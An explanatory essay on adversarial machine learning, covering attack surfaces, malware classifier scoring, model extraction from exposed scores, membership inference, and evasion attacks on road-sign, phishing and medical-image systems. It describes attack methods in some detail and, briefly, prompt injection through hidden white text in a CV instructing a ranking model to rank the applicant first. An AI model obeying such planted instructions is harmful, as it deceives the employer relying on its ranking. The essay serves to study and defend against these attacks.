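# Attack surfaces created by AI in high-stakes decisions, and machine learning for malware detection

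## Programs, malware and learned decisions: the background

Machine learning builds software by training it on examples. To separate spam from ordinary mail, a programmer can write rules, or can instead collect messages that people have already sorted and run a procedure that finds numbers which reproduce the sorting. The second approach produces a learned system, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not only from rules that programmers wrote. Learned systems now take part in high-stakes decisions, where errors can lead to the loss of lives, liberty, large sums of money or essential services. They help to read medical scans, block suspicious payments and steer cars, and security companies use them to recognise malicious programs.

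Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned systems. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count more than 11,000 papers on it from 2021 to July 2024 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Much of the field's vocabulary comes from older work on the security of ordinary programs.

### Attack surface, vulnerability, attack

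A building's attack surface is all the places where someone outside can try to get in, push something in or pull something out, such as its doors, windows, loading bay and letterbox. A vulnerability is a flaw at one of those places, such as a back door whose lock no longer catches. An attack is somebody's use of the flaw. A shed with one broken door has a much smaller attack surface than an office block with forty sound doors, but the shed has a serious vulnerability and the office block has no known one.

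NIST's official definitions are similar. It defines an *attack surface* as every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, change something or take data out, and a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. Its definition of *attack* includes unsuccessful attempts.

The inputs to a web server, the program that answers requests for web pages, include the address a visitor asks for, text typed into forms, uploaded pictures and cookies (small pieces of stored data that a browser sends back). The *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, also counts the ways out as part of the attack surface, since an attacker may want to extract data rather than insert it. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System’s Attack Surface*, call the pieces of code that receive data from outside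 "entry points" and those that send data out "exit points". A web server's entry points include the code that reads its configuration files and the code that calls other servers. An attacker who can write to a file that the server later reads can therefore get data into the server without sending it a request. Training data often reach a learned system by a similarly indirect path.

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea of an attack surface informally, for the Windows operating system, and tried to measure it. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, listed twenty kinds of feature that were likely openings for attackers, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts, gave each a weight and added them up. Windows Server 2003 in its default state scored well below earlier versions. Switching on its built-in web server raised the total only slightly,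 whereas doing so on Windows NT 4.0 raised it dramatically.

The weights came from the authors' knowledge of Windows, which is the method's weakness. When Manadhata and Wing tried it on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to set the weights, so they counted every feature equally. They later replaced expert judgement with the ratio of the damage an attacker could do through a resource to the effort needed to gain access to it. Even so, they compare only similar systems. A large attack surface means that an attacker can probably exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort and do more harm, but they warn that it does not imply many vulnerabilities.

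Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability more exactly, by subtraction. Let Beh(Intend) be the set of all sequences of steps that a program is meant to be able to go through, and Beh(Actual) the set of those it can go through in fact. Then

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

and a vulnerability is any difference between the two designs that puts a sequence into this set. In their example, a program should process text of up to 512 characters and reject anything longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, an over-long text can lead the computer to run instructions hidden inside it. That sequence belongs to the actual behaviour and not to the intended one. The repair is as definite as the flaw: add the check.

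All this assumes that somebody can state the intended behaviour. Manadhata and Wing remark that developers rarely write formal specifications even for ordinary software. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a program that must tell a tumour from a shadow, or a harmful file from a harmless one, which is the main reason for training such a program on examples.

### How a classifier reaches a verdict

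A classifier is a learned system that sorts inputs into classes, for instance "malicious" and "harmless". Each input first becomes a list of features, which are measured properties expressed as numbers. Suppose a very simple malware classifier uses three features of a file:

- *r*, the share of the file that looks like random data, as compressed or encrypted content does;
- *w*, which is 1 if the program asks to write into another program's memory and 0 if it does not;
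- *c*, which is 1 if the file carries a valid certificate from a known publisher and 0 if it does not.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. With weights invented for the occasion:

z = 2r + 1.5w − 3c − 1.5

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A file with r = 0.9 and w = 1 but no certificate has z = 1.8 and a score of 0.86. Adding a certificate lowers z to −1.2 and the score to 0.23. Working detectors use far more features and often combine them in much more complex ways, but they still typically output a score.

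To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system treats the input as malicious. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one message 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5 both go to the spam folder, and with 0.95 only the first does. Google advises against a threshold of 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when one class is rare, and both are usually true of malware detection.

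The weights come from training. The procedure starts from arbitrary weights, scores a large number of files whose true class is known, and measures how wrong the scores are with a formula called a loss function. For logistic regression the loss on one file is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the score and y is 1 for a malicious file and 0 for a harmless one. The file that scored 0.86 adds a loss of about 0.15 if it really is malicious and about 2 if it is harmless, so confident mistakes cost the most. The procedure then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this until the loss stops falling. Nobody decides that a certificate should count for minus three; the figure falls out of the examples. Whoever can change the examples can therefore change the figure.

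Vassilev and colleagues call this period the training stage. Attackers can act during this stage or during the deployment stage that follows, when the finished model receives new, unlabeled inputs.

### Ten files and three rates

Suppose a detector has scored ten files, four of them malicious. The last three columns show which files it flags at three thresholds.

| File | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
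|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | malicious | 0.97 | flag | flag | flag |
| B | malicious | 0.91 | flag | flag | flag |
| C | harmless | 0.86 | flag | flag | – |
| D | malicious | 0.72 | flag | flag | – |
| E | harmless | 0.58 | flag | flag | – |
| F | malicious | 0.41 | flag | – | – |
| G | harmless | 0.33 | flag | – | – |
| H | harmless | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| I | harmless | 0.11 | – | – | – |
| J | harmless | 0.04 | – | – | – |

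At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags five files. Three are malicious (true positives) and two are harmless (false positives). It lets one malicious file through (a false negative) and correctly passes four harmless ones (true negatives). Google gives the standard formulas for three rates calculated from these counts.

- The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags: true positives divided by all malicious files, here 3/4, or 75%. Papers on machine learning often call it recall or the true positive rate.
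- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless files that it flags: false positives divided by all harmless files, here 2/6, or 33%.
- Precision is the share of flagged files that are in fact malicious, here 3/5, or 60%.

The false alarm rate and precision both concern false positives, and people easily confuse them. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless files that the detector flags, while precision is the share of flagged files that are malware. The false alarm rate tells the owner of a harmless program how likely the detector is to block it. Precision helps an analyst decide whether an alert is worth investigating, and it also depends on how common malware is among the files scanned.

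Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminates the false alarms but also loses one of the three correct detections. The detector now flags only A and B, for a detection rate of 50%, a false alarm rate of zero and a precision of 100%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches all four malicious files but also flags three of the six harmless ones, for a precision of 4/7, or 57%. As the threshold rises, the detection rate and the false alarm rate can only fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, but it can also fall. It is higher at 0.4 (4/6, or 67%) than at 0.5, because the only additional file flagged at 0.4 is F, which is malicious.

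No threshold sorts these ten files correctly, because the harmless file C scores higher than the malicious files D and F. C might be the file from the worked example, perhaps a debugging tool. Programmers' tools have good reasons to write into other programs' memory, and small developers often don't have certificates. Only better features or better training would move C below D. The threshold only determines which mistakes the detector makes, so choosing one means weighing the harm of missing a program that encrypts a hospital's records against the harm of a false alarm that shuts down its payroll software.

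Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not show this. It is 70% at the two lower thresholds and rises to 80% at 0.9, where the detector misses half the malware. A detector that never flagged anything would still be right 60% of the time.

### Malware and signatures

Malware is software made or used to harm the owner of the computer it runs on, although this definition is harder to apply than it sounds. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, called it the most common external threat to most computers. They said antivirus software was the most widely used technical control against malware, and advised organisations to install it on every machine for which a satisfactory product exists.

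The oldest way for antivirus software to recognise malware is the signature, a fixed pattern that identifies a known malicious file. The strictest form of signature is a hash, a short string that a hash function computes from a file of any size. Two different files practically never give the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. After examining a malicious file, an antivirus company adds the file's hash to a list. The product on each customer's computer hashes every new file and checks the list for the result.

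The method is fast, needs few resources, and almost never flags a harmless file as malware. If ten criminal groups share the same program, one hash is enough to block it whichever group uses it. Paine (2023) adds in *Indicators of Compromise* that a small firm can use such lists without much training, whereas machine learning alerts need people to check whether they are real.

This precision is also a weakness. Hash functions are designed so that the slightest change to the input scrambles the whole output. Changing one byte of the file, perhaps a letter in a message that the program never displays, can leave the program's behavior the same but give the file a completely different hash from the one on the list. According to Paine, recompiling the code (translating it into machine instructions again) is enough to change the hash. A signature can also describe a characteristic run of bytes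 inside the file, which still matches after changes elsewhere but fails if the change falls within that run.

Defenders rank such clues by how hard they are for an attacker to change, in a scheme called the Pyramid of Pain. Hashes are at the bottom, followed by the network addresses that the malware contacts and then the traces it leaves on a machine. The attacker's tools and working methods are at the top because they are the hardest to replace, but they are also the hardest for a defender to identify. Machine learning is attractive because a classifier doesn't need an exact match. A file that differs from a known one by a single byte has nearly the same features, so it usually gets nearly the same score.

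### Threat models

A detector's security can only be judged against a specified attacker. A threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows and can change.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the kind of damage intended. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, for example by causing so many false alarms that the staff switch it off. Another may want particular wrong answers, such as a "harmless" verdict on one malicious file. A third may want information about the model or the data behind it.

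Attackers' knowledge of the system they target ranges from full to almost none. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the design of the model. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case because a defence that holds against it should also hold against weaker opponents. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, as anyone with a copy of an antivirus product can. Vassilev and colleagues consider these attacks the most practical, since they need only the access that ordinary users have. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and may know, for instance, which features a detector measures but not its weights.

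An attacker's capability is what they can access, such as the inputs, some of the training examples or their labels, the model's parameters, or the source code of the learning software. What the attacker cannot do matters just as much. A malware writer can change a program at will, but it must still run and do its damage. Someone who wants a car to misread a road sign can put a sticker on the sign but cannot access the pixels in the camera. An experiment that gives this second attacker more or less access does not measure the danger on the road.

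Malware detection was one of the first fields where these problems mattered. The earliest attacks through corrupted training data that Vassilev and colleagues record were against security tools. They targeted a system that generated signatures for worms (malware that spreads by itself) in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. Researchers have since fooled classifiers for Windows malware, PDF documents and Android apps. A malware detector is itself a high-stakes learned system, because a wrong verdict either lets an intruder in or disables a program that somebody needs. Attackers write some of the files it examines, and they can buy a copy of the detector and keep rewriting a file until it passes. Installing a detector therefore blocks some attacks on a computer but also gives attackers a new target, the model.

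## Why handing a decision to AI gives attackers new routes

A bank that lets a model approve loans gives attackers a new target, much as a company does when it installs a malware detector. The argument that this makes new attacks possible has four premises.

1. A learned system's behaviour depends on data that outsiders can influence.
2. The system errs on some inputs, and outsiders can find such inputs.
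3. Its output triggers an action that matters.
4. Somebody gains when the action is wrong.

Where all four conditions hold, somebody has a motive to cause a wrong decision and a new means of doing so. A model that sorts holiday photographs may make many mistakes, but nobody profits from them. This argument shows that attacks are possible, but not how common they are or whether the process that the model replaced was any safer.

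*Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Herpig, 2019), published by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now called interface), gave policymakers an early version of this argument. Herpig divides the attack surface of machine learning according to who controls it. The owner controls the computers that train and run the model, but not the outside world, which supplies much of the data. For example, a company cannot guard every stop sign that its cars will pass.

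Herpig gives the example of a monitor that learns a company's normal network traffic while in use and raises an alarm at anything unusual, such as every computer starting up at 4 a.m. on a Saturday. An attacker who already controls some of the machines could switch on a few more each Saturday until the monitor treats the pattern as normal. The monitor's code would contain no error, and it would have learned as designed.

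Herpig also warns that if several models rely on one another's outputs, one corrupted verdict can lead to a series of wrong decisions before any person looks at them. Ordinary programs pass on errors too, but companies and armies adopt machine learning partly to gain speed and remove human steps, where someone might have noticed the error. Herpig suggests requiring human approval for certain decisions.

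Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, also becomes harder. Investigators must first tell an attack from a developer's mistake, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain the model's decision. They must then find the stage at which the attacker interfered, perhaps months earlier and in another company's data. If somebody sticks patches on a road to misdirect self-driving cars, it may be impossible to prove who did it.

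### Entry points along the life of a system

Arranged by the life of a system, the kinds of access that Vassilev and colleagues distinguish give five main entry points.

| Entry point | What an outsider does there | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds, alters or deletes examples or labels | Poisoning |
| Model file | Alters the model, or the code that trains it, before the owner installs it | A backdoor or lower accuracy |
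| Live input | Changes the object, file or image that the model judges | Evasion |
| Query interface | Sends many inputs and records the answers | A copy of the model, or facts about its training data |
| Connected documents and tools | Places text where a language model will read it | Prompt injection, which can make the system leak data or take unwanted actions |

Some of these routes resemble attacks on ordinary software. Criminals were tampering with programs prior to delivery long before anyone shared trained models, and Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to an old attack on databases, in which text typed into a form runs as a command. Both injection attacks work because data and instructions arrive through the same channel. Herpig points out that attacks through training data have no such precedent, because conventional software does not learn from data.

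Repair also differs, because a model that misjudges an input has no faulty line to correct, unlike the program with the missing length check. The owner can retrain the model, but retraining preserves the fault if poisoned examples are still in the data. Vassilev and colleagues also contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, which often rests on proofs of security under stated conditions. The widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so most defences are methods that have seemed to work so far.

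### Attacks through the answers

Each answer from a model carries some information about its weights. The three-feature malware classifier described earlier turned a weighted sum z into a score p. Anyone who sees p can reverse the calculation:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each score therefore gives one linear equation with four unknowns, the three weights and the constant. A file with all three features at zero scores 0.182, so z, which here equals the constant, is −1.5. A second file, which differs only in that it requests write access to another program's memory, scores 0.5. Its z is 0, so the weight for that feature is 1.5. Two more files give the remaining weights. After four queries the attacker has the whole model and can see that a publisher's certificate lowers the score more than anything else.

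Real models are much harder to copy, particularly if they return only a verdict and no score. According to Vassilev and colleagues, theorists have shown that exact copying is impossible in general, and that even building a copy that always gives the same answers takes a prohibitive amount of computation in the worst case. But an attacker rarely needs either, because inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. The attacker can test thousands of altered files on a rough copy without the owner seeing any of the queries. Owners can limit the number of queries to their own model or look for suspicious ones, though Vassilev and colleagues expect determined attackers with enough resources to get around both measures.

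Researchers copied a commercial mail filter using its own scores. Proofpoint's Email Protection wrote its spam scores into message headers, the technical lines sent with an email that mail programs usually hide. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's public database of software flaws, anyone who collected enough scores could train a copycat model and use it to write emails that the filter would rate favourably. On some customers' systems, outsiders could get the scores by emailing an address that did not exist, because the message bounced back with its headers attached.

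Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes the effect of the copying, but not that it happened. The score was an intermediate figure in a spam engine. The product did not use it directly to block spam and did not use it at all to detect viruses. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. The company rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, a low severity, and advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses. It had an obvious interest in a low rating, but its reasons are sound. A copy goes out of date when the original changes, and a copy of one component does not predict the verdict of the whole product. Vassilev and colleagues list the case among research demonstrations that did not lead to real-world attacks.

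A model's answers can also reveal facts about its training examples. Training lowers the loss on those examples, so a model tends to be more confident about a record it was trained on than about a similar new one. The simplest *membership inference* attack uses this difference to guess whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker calculates the model's loss on the record and guesses "yes" if it falls below a threshold, often the average loss on the training examples. Suppose the threshold is 0.05. If a diagnostic model gives a patient's true condition a score of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the guess is "yes". If the score is 0.80, the loss is 0.22 and the guess is "no". The method makes mistakes because some records are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. In more elaborate versions, the attacker trains extra models with and without the record and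 compares how they behave.

If everyone in the training data has a rare disease, an attacker who learns that a person's record is in that data also learns the person's diagnosis. Other attacks estimate what share of the training records has some sensitive attribute, or produce an image resembling those used to train a face recognition system. Attackers can also extract pieces of training data from models that generate text or images.

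The main protection is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. For every set S of possible results, the training procedure M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, including one person can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%, so the result reveals very little about that person. But noise reduces accuracy, and organisations often choose much larger values of ε. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which by the same formula allows including one person to multiply a result's probability by more than 300 million. This is a worst-case bound, and the true leakage may be far smaller. It is hard to estimate, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it with trial attacks. Differential privacy protects the records but doesn't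 stop someone from copying the model.

Attackers often don't need such methods. Herpig reports that in February 2019 a security researcher found an unprotected database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese company that supplied face recognition to the police. The database held the identity numbers, addresses, photographs and movements of about 2.5 million people.

### How well the premises hold

Outsiders influence the live input of almost any system that deals with the public. Bank applicants, for example, supply their own documents. Outsiders' influence over training data varies much more. A spam filter that keeps learning from incoming mail is trained on spammers' messages every day, but outsiders have far less influence over a hospital model trained once on the hospital's own archive.

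Every useful classifier makes errors, so the second premise depends on how hard they are to find. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods that see only a model's answers can usually fool it with fewer than a thousand queries. That assumes the model answers outsiders promptly and consistently, and many models do not. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's spam defences as a funnel with four layers. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, which is where most academic attacks on such systems begin. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. The response may be a ban, a puzzle to solve or nothing for the moment, and the same post may get different responses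 at different times.

The owner largely decides whether the third premise holds. An attacker gains less by manipulating a score that only changes the order in which a radiologist looks at scans than by manipulating one that decides who gets a scan at all.

Whether anyone gains from fooling an AI system depends on the field, but attackers clearly do in fraud, spam and malware. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity service that checked faces for US state unemployment offices, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else.

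In other cases, an attacker's motive can be hard to find. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Some would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics had fooled a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to do so. They conclude that most applications may have no immediate need for models built to resist attack, because other design choices can remove the risk at lower cost. A catalogue of published cases omits attacks that victims never noticed or never reported, but it is still fair to ask who would plausibly carry out an attack.

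Even where all four premises hold, the new system may be no worse than the old one. A loan officer can take a bribe, believe a forged payslip or give in to threats. A Belfer Center report of August 2019 named human tasks taken over by AI as one of the five areas that attacks on AI would affect first, but replacing a person with a model also closes some routes, such as bribery. The net change depends largely on how often an attack can be repeated. Suppose that a corrupt loan officer charges $2,000 for each false approval, whereas finding an alteration to a payslip that the model misreads costs $20,000 once, plus $10 for each use. For *n* loans, bribing the officer costs 2,000*n* dollars and attacking the model costs 20,000 + 10*n*. A criminal who wants up to ten loans spends less by bribing the officer, and one who wants eleven or more spends less by attacking the model. If many banks use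 the same model, the criminal can also reuse the alteration at other banks, while the officer can approve loans at only one.

These prices are imaginary, and direct comparisons between people and models under attack are scarce. One comes from *phishing*, in which a fake web page imitates a real company's to steal passwords. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people pages that had got past a working detector. Some of the pages also fooled most of the participants, and others did not. Replacing the detector with a human check would have helped little against the pages that fooled most people, but the others got through only because a machine was judging them.

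### Whether real attackers need machine learning

Many academic attacks use a *gradient*, a list of how fast a model's score changes as each feature changes. An attacker who has the gradient knows which changes will lower the score fastest. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues, argues that criminals seldom use this method. A search of the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, gave two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

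They then examined the records of a commercial phishing detector that compares web pages with those of well-known brands. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasion. The tricks were crude, and none required knowledge of the model. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23, and cropped it in 20. Some had left out the name or logo. Phishers have used several of these methods for decades.

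The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in which entrants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by altering the pages without changing how they looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners used only 320 queries, but needed two people and all 42 days of the contest. A lone entrant who used 608 queries finished in 12 days. Academic papers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the skilled labour that a criminal would also have to pay for.

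The phishing study's evidence is incomplete because it looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain. The detector might have confidently classified a page optimised with gradients as harmless, which would have excluded it from the study. The method was therefore likely to catch attacks that partly fooled the detector and miss those that fooled it completely. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that an analyst can hardly ever tell a calculated change from a lucky guess. In the slides for their February 2023 conference talk, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

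Later work has narrowed the disagreement but has not confirmed any criminal use of gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection by describing an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This attacker follows much the same procedure as one with gradients, but searches less efficiently. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues about systems that watch networks for intruders. Outsiders cannot see such a model's weights or freely query it, and the features of network traffic depend on one another so closely that an attacker cannot adjust them one at a time. The paper cites the earlier finding and adds no new incidents. Meanwhile, language models have made crude methods more useful, because prompt injection can take as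 little as one sentence placed where the model will read it.

None of the four premises involves gradients. The blurred logos support the argument because outsiders found them, a working detector handled them badly, and they helped someone commit fraud. The objection does count against how researchers have studied attacks and defences. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on the subject from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 63% tested on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. A company that spends its whole budget defending against gradient-based attacks may still let the cropped logos through.

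### Gaming, attack and accident

Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applications. One applicant sees "stakeholder management" among the requirements in the advertisement and puts the phrase in her CV four times. If she has done such work, she is gaming the system by presenting true information in the form that scores best, as people also did for human recruiters. If she has never done it, she is lying, but the lie does not depend on the model, because it would also deceive a recruiter who read the CV.

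Another applicant adds the same words in white letters on a white background. A recruiter looking at the page can't see them, but software that extracts the text picks up every word. Handing the decision to a machine makes this attack possible, because the trick relies on the difference between what a person sees and what the software processes. It is still an attack even if the hidden words are true, although the employer may then lose nothing. If the hidden text is an instruction to rank the applicant first, the attack is prompt injection.

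These cases differ in whether the person is seeking a result that the employer would refuse if it knew everything that had been done, and in whether the method works only because a model has replaced a person. Both are true of the white text. Calling it an attack does not settle whether it is wrong. Herpig uses the word without moral judgement and gives the example of someone who wears special glasses to defeat a repressive government's face recognition.

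A model can also fail with no adversary present. For example, the ranking model might mark down everyone whose CV has two columns because its software jumbles the lines. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out of their taxonomy. Herpig also distinguishes attacks from accidents by intent, though a sound system has to withstand both. Accidents may well be more common than attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 4,600 pages that the phishing detector could not classify confidently, and nearly all were uncertain merely because they were unlike its training data, for example because a brand had a new logo. A phisher who learned of this weakness could deliberately choose brands with new logos, and the detector's records would look much the same as before.

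## Inputs designed to be misread: vehicles, medicine and identity checks

A phisher who picks brands with new logos is looking for inputs that a detector already gets wrong. In evasion, the attacker takes an input that the model judges correctly and changes it until the model misjudges it. Write f(x) for the model's verdict on an input x, y for the correct verdict, and S for the set of changes that the attacker can make. Evasion means finding a change d such that

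d ∈ S and f(x + d) ≠ y

Researchers call the altered input x + d an *adversarial example*. A targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong verdict, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong verdict.

S, the set of changes an attacker can make, defines much of the threat model. In research on images, S usually contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most a small amount, often 8/255 of the full range, because people rarely notice changes of that size. For an attacker who puts stickers on a road sign, S instead contains drastic changes to part of the sign, and a change has to work from many distances and angles.

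### Why small changes add up

In a simple example, a linear model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means "stop sign", and one picture scores +0.8. An attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.1 lowers those with positive weights by 0.1 and raises those with negative weights by the same amount. Each change takes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 off the score, so all 1,000 together lower it by 1.0, from +0.8 to −0.2.

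More generally, if no feature may change by more than ε, the largest possible shift in the score is

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which grows with the number of features. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided the direction of each of the 1,000 changes, the score would typically move by only about 0.03. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on a calculated pattern that is no stronger. Even a tiny colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with weights of the same size, changes of 8/255 (about 0.03) are enough to shift the score by 0.96.

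Neural networks, the layered models used in most image recognition, are nonlinear, but for small changes to the input their scores behave roughly like those of a linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights.

### Three ways to find the change

An attacker who has the model can calculate the gradient. The *fast gradient sign method* moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the model's loss. *Projected gradient descent* takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit.

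An attacker who doesn't have the model can still send it queries. If the model returns scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a verdict, the attacker can start from an input the model already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original input as long as the verdict stays wrong.

The remaining method is transfer. The attacker calculates the change on their own model, possibly without querying the target, and then tries the result on the target. Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments in which a single pattern, when added to most images, caused errors in networks of several designs. This suggests that models trained for the same task divide up the possible inputs in similar ways, though how similar varies a great deal.

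### Stickers on road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier classify it as a speed limit sign. This worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

The classifier only had to name a sign, but a car's software must also find it in a street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported in response that programs which do both still recognised the altered sign. Other researchers later fooled such programs, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system.

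Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well these results hold for cars on sale. They borrowed or rented four recent models from some of the best-selling car brands in the US and rebuilt three published attacks that hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the software. They designed the stickers using two publicly available kinds of model, then drove each car past the altered signs three times, at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source model, two worked every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred to an unfamiliar model. The attacks' published success rates also did not match their ranking in these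 tests. The method with a reported rate of 89.8% fooled no car, while one of the two successes came from a method with a reported rate of 18.9%.

Part of the explanation may be that some cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars had kept the sign in memory. Such a car needs to recognise a sign only once on its approach, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work at every moment. If the sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of 20 moments, and these chances are independent, it has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding the sign throughout. Real chances are not independent, because successive video frames look alike, but Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they rescored earlier attacks. The success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50%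 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted all six stickers and the car that two of them fooled had it. Poor transfer of the attacks from public models to the manufacturers' own probably matters at least as much. The low speed may also have made the cars seem more resistant, since they get many more chances to recognise a sign at 5 mph than at 40.

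The same memory helps an attacker who wants a car to register a sign that does not exist, because the car only has to misread once. If the attack has a 10% chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, it will work at least once 88% of the time. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns, made with an image generator, that look to people like advertising logos or graffiti but that sign recognition software reads as a stop sign or speed limit. The paper reports a 97% success rate against the systems of two leading car brands. The poor results for hiding signs therefore don't show that cars resist phantom ones.

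### What a sticker adds to vandalism

A vandal with a spanner can remove a stop sign without knowing anything about machine learning, and removing it endangers every driver who does not know the junction. A sticker on the sign is less useful to someone who just wants to cause a crash, because human drivers will still stop and, according to Wang and colleagues' figures, most cars that read signs will still recognise the sign.

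The sticker's clearest advantage is stealth. Residents notice and report a missing stop sign, but they can still read a sign with a few stickers on it, so it may stay up for months. The stickers also harm only cars that rely on software that misreads the sign, which might suit an attacker who wants to discredit a particular manufacturer.

It is less clear that stickers work on a larger scale. An attacker can print many copies of a design, but somebody still has to go to each sign, just as they would to remove the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera, which affects whatever the camera films but requires access to the car. Phantom signs are easier to spread. Ma and colleagues suggest putting them on billboards, the backs of vehicles and even clothing, so an attacker could drive the pattern along a motorway. A car that detected the pattern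 as a 5 km/h speed limit might brake suddenly in fast traffic.

Ma and colleagues also argue that such patterns are legally plausible because they resemble ordinary street images and break no traffic regulations. This would offer little protection to someone who meant to cause a collision, but a prosecutor would have to prove that intent, which would be harder than if the person had been caught unscrewing a stop sign. Deniability and stealth therefore mainly help an attacker who expects an investigation or wants to repeat the attack.

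### Medical images and the people who profit

In medicine, the person best placed to alter an image may also gain from a wrong result. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers in three clinical fields, with high success rates both with and without access to the model. They argue that medicine may be uniquely susceptible, partly because the way health care is paid for creates incentives for fraud.

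Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a model rates the photograph as suspicious. The clinic takes the photograph, earns a fee for each operation, and can alter the file before sending it. It meets all four conditions for an attack without breaking into any computers. An outsider would first have to break into the hospital's computers, and could then do as much harm by swapping two patients' scans as by altering one.

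The clinic could also use a cruder method, such as sending a photograph of someone else's melanoma. That would deceive a human reviewer as well as the model, but the insurer might find the same picture in another claim. An adversarial example shows the patient's own mole, and if a reviewer later sees that the mole was harmless, the clinic can blame the model.

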